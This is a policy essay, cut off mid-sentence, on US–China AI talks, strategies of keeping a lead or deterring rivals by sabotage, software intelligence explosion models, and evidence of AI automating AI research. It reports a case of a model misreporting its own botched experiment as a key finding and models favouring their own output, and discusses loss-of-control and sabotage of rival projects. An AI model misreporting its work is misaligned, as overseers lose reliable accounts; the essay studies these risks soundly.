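In October 2025 the Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do so safely and controllably. Tens of thousands of people have signed it, including researchers and public figures. It asks for much more than *Pacing the Frontier*, which sought only the ability to slow down. The signatories are self-selected, so their number does not measure wider public opinion. They also did not have to endorse inspections, limits on research or action against countries that refuse.

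Governments have made much less progress. Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent led the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations in New York in September 2026, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to hold another dialogue in November. The summit produced no formal agreement on AI, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*.

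Officials have not compared either the channel or the dialogue to a limit on development. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but in official American usage the term means AI in general. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

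In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian suggested that China and the United States could use the November talks to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what should follow if one side failed to do so. It also wanted more countries to have a voice. A duty to report, with consequences for failing to, would be a small binding rule that governments could test without giving up any AI development. Bessent described a looser agenda on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models and set up a direct line for warnings.

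Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation that could "control or stifle" AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's official account of the meeting mentioned no specific safety mechanism. Xi's position is closer to supporting a treaty than Trump's, but a call for coordination is easy to make, and he did not offer to halt or slow Chinese development.

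The main result Bessent reported was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work. Even a strict version would restrict only how armies use AI, so both countries could still train more capable systems as fast as they liked.

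As of 5 December, there was no clear public record that officials had held, postponed or cancelled the separate November dialogue, and no result had been published. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may have treated Shenzhen as part of it. In the Caixin article, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong.

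An incident channel would fit the first stage of the MIRI plan, which begins with transparency and confidence-building. The later stages require both governments to accept limits on their own developers, and Trump's opposition to global rules is an obstacle to that. Bessent sees no conflict between the military understanding and continued competition. After returning from Shenzhen, he said American companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

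## The case for keeping a lead or deterring rivals

Bessent values an American lead as a defence against rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead could also improve safety, because a country that is comfortably ahead has room to slow down. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote his hope that a healthy lead would allow the United States to "cash in" part of it, for example by putting extra work into alignment during an intelligence explosion. Washington could then set up international safety rules from a position of strength. Other strategists doubt that rivals would let this happen, and they prefer to keep every bid for superintelligence vulnerable to sabotage. Much of the appeal of both strategies is that they don't require rivals to trust one another, at a time when US–China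 talks are producing so little.

### How much delay a lead can buy

If a country is ahead of a rival that keeps working, it can delay its own work by at most the length of its lead before the rival catches up. With a seven-month lead, it could stop completely for seven months or work at half speed for fourteen. Either way, it would end up seven months behind its original schedule.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group whose index combines many benchmarks into one scale. The gap has varied between four and fourteen months, so a plan based on the average could run out of time early. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, put the gap at "several months or more". By contrast, Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found the gap had "effectively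 closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March. A small difference in scores can still represent months of work, but the two indexes also disagree about who has led. Stanford found that the countries had traded first place several times since early 2025, while American models have always led on Epoch's index.

These estimates don't directly measure how long a leader could wait. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes between a backward-looking gap, how long ago the leader was at the rival's current level, and a forward-looking gap, how long the rival will need to reach the leader's current level. Published figures are usually backward-looking, but a leader planning to slow down needs to know the forward-looking gap, and estimating it requires a forecast of the rival's chips, talent and help from AI. Theft could reduce that gap to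 almost nothing, and Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A rival can also download open-weight models, and Epoch AI found that the best of these have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026.

A lead of a few months is a much larger gap in capability in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. Suppose AI takes over most AI research and makes progress ten times as fast. A seven-month lead would then equal almost six years of progress at the old rate. If the whole takeoff lasted less than seven months, the leader would have superintelligence before its rival's takeoff began. If it lasted five years, the rival would be fairly close behind throughout and would have time to copy or steal what it lacked.

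Aschenbrenner wants the leader to use its lead to pause during the takeoff, when researchers could study systems close to the dangerous ones. But a pause would also sacrifice the most progress then. If progress were ten times faster than before, a leader that overestimated its lead by a week would lose more than two months' worth of progress at the old rate.

The United States could currently use its lead over China to slow down only if a law or an agreement slowed all of its leading AI companies. A company that stopped alone for seven months would probably fall behind its closely matched American competitors before a Chinese one caught up. Amodei hopes that coordinated pacing would provide time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Coordination could protect each company's position against the others, but he wants a year or two, which is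 longer than a seven-month lead, so something else would also have to slow China.

A lead gives alignment researchers extra time only if the leader slows down, so the government would also have to want to slow down. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration seeks "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task is to avoid "squandering our advantage". Officials who thought this way might object that a safety delay would squander that advantage.

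Aschenbrenner's plan is vaguer about what happens after the United States wins the AI race. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States would have to intimidate China into accepting its safety rules, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator in the United States.

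### Slowing the rival with export controls

A leader can also gain time by slowing its rival. If the rival could progress at only half the leader's normal speed, a leader seven months ahead could stop for fourteen months before the rival caught up. Chip export controls could slow a rival because developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train models and run experiments. Anthropic credits the controls, along with American and allied innovation, for the democracies' substantial lead in computing power, but concedes that Chinese developers are "not far behind" in the models.

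Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import advanced chips could rent them in a data centre abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted this with a rule that took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will divert them. Qualifying American companies are exempt, subject to reporting.

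In its announcement, BIS (2026) uses "super intelligence (SI) chips" in the official sense, so the rule can affect ordinary commercial AI as well as any attempt at superintelligence.

Controls take time to work because they do not remove the chips a rival already has. A rule adopted at the start of a takeoff lasting weeks would do little, but one adopted a year or two earlier could leave the rival with much less computing power when takeoff began. Rendall and colleagues argue that the American government has not always behaved as if it were in a race, citing its decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

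China may not be racing. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers want to apply AI across manufacturing, health care and government services, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. If he is right, the United States has more time than the gap in model quality suggests, and less reason to hurry. But China's aims could change, and Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race may itself prompt China to start racing.

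### Deterrence by sabotage

A lead is useful only if rivals let the leader keep it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to intervene. A state with sole control of superintelligence might overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and a state that lost control of its system would endanger everyone, so rivals would have reason to sabotage the project. The paper calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

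MAIM works only if each state can see where its rivals' large AI projects are and what those projects are doing. The most important activity to detect would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as a bid for dominance because it could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. States would first monitor each other through espionage and might later agree on inspections.

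The threat is to disable the project in increasingly severe steps. A state could covertly sabotage training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and bomb them as a last resort. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that these attacks would be preemptive, unlike nuclear retaliation, and compare them to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They consider frontier projects easy targets because data centres are so large and hot that they are hard to put underground, most companies have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.

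A state has less reason to start a project that it expects its rivals to disable. It could protect its data centres, but that would take resources away from research and alarm its rivals. According to the theory, each state would therefore keep its work visible and vulnerable as long as the others did the same. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that this could eventually lead to slow recursive self-improvement under joint supervision.

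Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well continue if there is any chance that sabotage will fail. Nuclear deterrence is stronger because an attacker risks losing cities it could keep by doing nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would still slow a determined state and force it to spend more on defence, and that a state that ignored repeated warnings would reveal its intentions. This is a good argument that MAIM could delay a state, but a weaker one that it would prevent an attempt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise expect deterrence to slow progress without halting it permanently.

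Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states would carry out the threat. Governments regard training AI as normal and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable, and the 2018 US nuclear posture review suggested that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. Chinese leaders might therefore accept the risk of American dominance to avoid nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change as security officials come to understand the stakes. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise red line. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks would provoke retaliation, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. But a rival might not notice that a developer had automated its research, whereas a blackout is immediately obvious.

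How well MAIM works depends heavily on takeoff speed. Rivals have to notice a project, judge the danger, decide to act and succeed. If this took three months, they could interrupt a takeoff lasting a year, but one lasting six weeks would be over before they could stop it. David Abecassis raises this problem in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years. If it is shorter, they propose setting the red line earlier, which would require more detailed knowledge of rivals' work.

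A takeoff driven by better software would be particularly hard to see. Satellites can spot a new data centre, but a developer could switch existing chips from serving customers to running AI researchers without changing the building. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's supporters acknowledge. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point calls this a problem of "threshold observability" and one of the clearest limits of the comparison with nuclear weapons.

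A slow takeoff would give rivals more time but might never give them a clear moment to act. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem", because no single advance may seem serious enough to justify an attack. Amodei attributes the acceleration to AI's work on its own successors and dates it to "roughly this summer". This gives their concern some support, since a rival would probably want a clearer event before attacking. MAIM therefore seems best suited to a takeoff that lasts at least several months and includes a step that rivals can recognize.

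Security creates a conflict between MAIM and keeping a lead. A leader needs strong defences to prevent rivals from stealing its models, but many of the same defences would stop covert sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable.

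### The Manhattan trap

Aschenbrenner and others have called for an American AI project modelled on the Manhattan Project. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for such a project are also reasons to avoid it. Its supporters assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and identify three dangers that follow from them.

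The first risk of racing is war, because rivals that believed they were about to lose their nuclear deterrent might attack before the project was finished. The racing state could avoid this if its rivals did not understand superintelligence, but then it would have little reason to race against them. It could try to hide the project, but the data centres would be very hard to conceal. Its rivals might also hold back because they thought they could still win, but the race would then be so close that nobody would have enough of a lead to slow down for safety work. Better security would make it harder for rivals to keep up by stealing the research, but it would also give them more reason to attack.

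The second danger is loss of control. If progress were gradual, rivals could usually keep up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires an extremely fast takeoff. On this argument, racing is unnecessary if takeoff is slow, and it is most dangerous if takeoff is fast because researchers would then have the least time to develop ways of controlling the system. The third danger is that the few people in charge of a controllable superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, making a coup much easier.

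Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments would prefer mutual restraint if each could be reasonably confident that the others were holding back. As evidence that racing leads to conflict, they cite a war game in which countries that had fallen behind regularly resorted to direct military action. This is only weak evidence about real governments, because the players did not face the consequences of a real war.

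A supporter of keeping a lead could reply that an advantage doesn't have to be decisive to be worth having. A moderately fast takeoff might make one country much richer and better armed without making its rivals defenceless. Those rivals might then decide that stopping the leading country was not worth a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman partly agree, saying that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

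Governments may also know less about superintelligence than the argument requires. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which makes a preventive attack less likely. A country might therefore race without provoking an attack, to protect itself in case a rival later recognized the stakes. It would still risk losing control of its own system, whatever its rivals believed.

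Wildeford and Delaney describe a more aggressive alternative in which the United States would protect its projects against sabotage, hide their progress and threaten massive retaliation against anyone who attacked them. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines, and it would keep a decisive American victory possible. But rivals would find it harder to tell whether they were in danger, so they might attack a project that was years from success.

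Supporters of MAIM agree with Katzke and Futerman that a race would tempt rivals to attack, but the two sides disagree about how to make restraint last. Katzke and Futerman think that once leaders understand the dangers, the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough". Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states will accept inspections without strong pressure, and think a credible threat of sabotage could supply it. In their view, deterrence could lead to the kind of verified agreement that Scher and colleagues want. The MIRI draft would still require some of the same capabilities, because it would allow its members to disrupt a dangerous project if diplomacy and sanctions failed.

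## How fast the transition could be

How well sabotage, a technological lead or a new law would work depends on whether takeoff lasts months or years. Much of the disagreement over how long it would last is about software. Chip factories take years to build, so a takeoff that had to wait for new ones could not be over in a few months. But a developer can run a better algorithm on the chips it already has. In a software intelligence explosion, such improvements would come faster and faster.

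### The feedback model

*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines what would happen once AI systems could do all the work of AI research. Better AI would do research faster, but the remaining improvements would be harder to find, because researchers tend to find the easy ones first. Progress would accelerate only if the gain in research speed outweighed the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

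The number r measures this balance. It is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input (all the research effort so far) doubles. Software efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing, so it doubles when a new algorithm achieves the same result with half the computing.

If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency requires twice as much research as the last, but the AI systems doing the research have become twice as productive, so it takes the same time. In general, each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, and the AI systems do it at twice the speed, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the first five take the following times:

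| r | Length of each doubling, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 17 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months |
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | 186 months |

In the bottom row, AI does all the research and progress still becomes very slow, so automating AI research is not enough for a fast takeoff. In the top row, the doublings shorten so quickly that even an infinite number of them would take less than 21 months. Infinite efficiency is impossible, so r would have to fall as algorithms approached their limits. The model can therefore describe only the early part of an explosion.

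The totals also depend on the assumption that the first doubling takes six months. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours that efficiency at AI companies grows tenfold a year, or doubles about every three and a half months. At that starting pace, five doublings at r = 2 would take about ten months. AI researchers might also, from the first day, be much faster than the people they replaced. If they were eight times as fast, the 17 months in the table would shrink to two, and the 186 months to under two years. A large enough initial jump could produce a burst of progress even when r is below 1, although it would fade.

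Five doublings make software 32 times as efficient. Nobody knows whether going from human-level AI to superintelligence would take more or less improvement than that, so the model predicts how the pace of progress changes during a takeoff more reliably than how long the takeoff lasts.

### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Eth and Davidson concluded from such evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. If the first doubling took six months, the first five would take 14 months at the top of that range, two years at the middle value, and 49 years at the bottom. The estimates are still too uncertain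 to show whether progress would speed up or slow down.

Davidson and Houlden combined their range for r with guesses about the initial speed-up and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They estimate about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, to which both new chips and better software contributed.

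The estimates may be too high because some algorithms work better at larger scale. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. The design might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A company that discovers it, scales up and then measures the gain would count two doublings of efficiency, when it would have counted only about a seventh of a doubling with the same number of chips. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a software intelligence explosion, in which the number of chips would stay roughly the same.

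Davidson thinks this bias is small in practice, because companies probably compare each new model with its recent predecessor, before compute has grown much. In another invented example, training compute triples in a year. The usual calculation gives an efficiency gain of 3.3 times, while testing the new algorithms at the old scale gives 2.5 times. If research input doubled that year, r would be 1.7 by the first method and 1.3 by the second. Both are above 1, but the correction would matter a great deal for an estimate already near 1. Davidson is guessing how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the figures needed to check this.

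### Scarce computing power

The main objection to the model is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests at AI companies use large numbers of expensive chips. A million AI researchers sharing the chips that a thousand people use today would spend most of their time waiting to run tests.

Limited computing for experiments could slow progress substantially. Suppose the model is changed so that research output depends equally on labour and on this computing, and doubling labour alone multiplies output by only 1.4. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the one before, and progress accelerates only if r is above 2. At Davidson and Houlden's middle value of 1.2, five doublings would take 50 months instead of 24. The constraint could also be stricter. If experiments take up a third of a project's time and cannot be shortened, even infinitely fast researchers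 would only triple the pace.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, as they have in the past, so a fixed stock of chips could run a growing number of experiments. If the compute needed per experiment fell as fast as software efficiency rose, the extra delay would disappear. This reply works best for ideas that researchers can test on a small scale. A design like the one in Davidson's example would look almost worthless in a small test, and researchers would need large runs, which are the scarcest, to discover its value.

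AI could also ease the shortage of computing power by choosing experiments better. Researchers could test this by having models and human experts design experiments and draw conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for both so that programming skill would not affect the result. If the models needed half as much computing per discovery, a fixed stock of chips would yield twice as many discoveries, a modest gain compared with the 32-fold gain from five doublings of software efficiency. To remove the bottleneck, the reduction in computing per discovery would have to keep growing on experiments as large as those at frontier companies.

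Training a model from scratch takes months, which is a further constraint. Eth and Davidson think developers could work around this too. With the same chips, a fourfold gain in efficiency lets a developer train an equally good model in about three weeks instead of three months, or spend the full three months training a much better one. The developer can't get the full benefit of both, so training time would slow an explosion but not necessarily prevent it.

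### Signs of acceleration

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) because he wanted developers to have a shared measure of progress. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, so a lower loss is better.

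*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model.

METR researchers Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range for the speedup as four to ten times, depending on how one fits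 the trend.

Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI would reach that range from 0.76 in five or six months at the new rate, but would have needed about three years at the old one. The timing therefore depends heavily on what caused the rate to change.

AI's help with research is one possible cause of a burst in AI progress, but gw (2026), in the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, suggests a more ordinary one. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. On this account, people did much of the work earlier and the results arrived together. gw does not claim to know that this is right, but treats it as the default explanation unless there is a better one.

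The earlier part of the curve fits this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Averaged across the break, from GPT-4 in early 2023 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by about 0.04 a year, twice the rate before the break and a quarter of the rate after it. The data also have weaknesses, since they come from a small sample of OpenAI's code and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during this period. Toby Ord, one of the two philosophers who argued in 2014 for pushing towards a slow takeoff, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this and thinks the figures should make people more confident that progress is accelerating.

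Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing his company's loss curve. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had never levelled off as OpenAI's had. The two companies use different test data, so their losses are not directly comparable. Anthropic also relies heavily on AI for its research, so the weaker acceleration there is some support for gw's explanation.

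Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes models capable, including the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 22-point gap is more than a year and a half of progress.

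Neither Epoch's index nor a similar one from METR shows a break in early 2026 to match the fall in OpenAI's loss. METR's researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a long chain of output, which would affect benchmark scores but not loss. Until someone tests this, the sevenfold figure is poor evidence that AI's abilities are improving seven times as fast. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 beat Epoch's earlier trend with a record score of 174, but one model is not enough to establish a new trend.

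Other measures show an acceleration that started before AI could contribute much to research. Epoch AI examined four measures and found that three sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, with these models improving two to three times as fast as others. The fourth, based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions. If so, some of the acceleration reflects what companies chose to train for.

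A model's time horizon, METR's best-known measure, is the length of task the model can complete about half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. For models released in 2025, the doubling time was about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*. Such tests get harder to build as models improve, because testers have to set longer tasks and find out how long people take to do them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

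### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The rise is steep, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster research gets done. If that 26% took no time and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger if AI also helps people with the other 74%, or smaller if they spend much of their time checking Claude's work.

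Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the amount of code written to estimate how much AI has sped up research. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so output did not rise eightfold, but Kwa found under several standard economic models that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. This result depends on lines of code being as useful and concise as before, but AI can write far more lines than a task needs. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

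Asking the researchers themselves doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic cited a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, but METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample and wording. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

METR had better access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had doubled. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can read METR's highest-level conclusions about risk but can't check most of the reasoning behind them.

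AI's own contribution may not fully explain the recent speed-up in AI progress. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that progress at Anthropic did the same in late 2025. Hardly anyone credits AI agents with the first change, since the agents of 2024 were too weak, and the second may have had the same cause. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced a larger class of model called Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Under either explanation, AI's own contribution to the speed-up would be smaller than a doubling suggests.

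AI working without help does less well on tests of open-ended work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards they use for employees. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues consider this a failure because they would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it.

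Such work still needs supervision. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In a self-improvement loop without people, the next experiments would have built on that finding.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason for caution about Anthropic's 26%, since models judged that work too. But the best average score rose from 65% to 82% in about a month.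 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%. Epoch had also dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

The effects of partial automation can look modest until shortly before they become very large. If AI did half of all research work instantly and people did the other half at their old pace, progress would only double. At 90% it would be ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times, unless computing became the bottleneck first. Epoch's results are therefore good evidence that the feedback loop in Eth and Davidson's model has not closed, but weak evidence about how long it will stay open. The remaining human share could shrink quickly, or the last few per cent could be by far the hardest to automate.

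### Telling months from years

Several observations would help to distinguish a takeoff of months from one of years.

| Observation | Expected before a takeoff of months | Expected before a takeoff of years |
|---|---|---|
| Time to double software efficiency, with chips held constant | Keeps shrinking as AI takes over research | Stays the same or grows |
| Trends in loss and capability | Keep getting steeper | Steepen after a particular advance, then straighten |
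| Experiments | AI needs less and less computing for each discovery | Progress depends on how many chips a developer has |
| Open-ended research | AI's work passes without human correction | People still choose the questions and catch the errors |
| The physical economy | Little visible change until very late | AI speeds up robotics, chipmaking and industry first |

The shape of the trends is the most useful clue in data that companies already publish. A backlog of delayed research or a new training method can steepen a curve once, while feedback of the kind in the top row of Davidson and Eth's model would steepen it repeatedly, with no new outside cause each time. OpenAI's loss curve has steepened once so far. If gw is right, it should soon return to roughly its earlier slope. A second steepening during 2027, without a large increase in computing, would be much harder to explain unless AI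 had contributed to it.

Direct estimates of r would be better still. Companies could test each year's algorithms at the previous year's scale, as Davidson proposes, and publish the gain and the growth in their research effort. An r well above 2 would point to acceleration even under the compute constraint described earlier, and an r well below 1 would suggest that any burst would fade. Lorica would also track what share of new-model development AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. Outsiders can run tests like Epoch's themselves, but they depend on companies to release most of the other evidence.

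Changes in the physical world are harder to hide than improvements in software. In an essay for Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra measures takeoff by how far technologies such as batteries, robots and spacecraft advance in each calendar year, counted in years of progress at the old human pace. On the slow view, AI can sharply accelerate its own development only after it has automated both the research and the physical work that development depends on. People would then see the effects in industry before AI could do all of a scientist's intellectual work, and the world would become unrecognizable within years after that. On the fast view, software improves first, inside a few data centres, while physical technology hardly changes. Centuries of technical progress then follow in months or less.

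Early signs of AI transforming industry would therefore be evidence for a slower takeoff, even if they looked alarming. The absence of such signs is harder to interpret, because factories and laboratories would look much the same in the months before a fast takeoff as they would if no takeoff were coming. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect no takeoff.

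## Whether restraint survives competition

Developers have to decide how careful to be without knowing whether takeoff would last months or years, or what their rivals will do. A developer that slows down is less likely to be first, and if a less careful company gets there instead, slowing down may not have made anyone safer. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, can show when this pressure leads developers to abandon restraint. AI companies' conduct since 2023 gives some idea of how strong the pressure has been.

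### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

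A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams, so a team doesn't care who wins if e is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The higher the maximum skill level, µ, the more skill matters compared with taking risks. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which is rarely enough to overtake a stronger team when µ is 10 but nearly always enough when µ is 0.1.

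Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, and every team chooses the same s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε × s × e/µ. But it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and its AI is now slightly more dangerous in those, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

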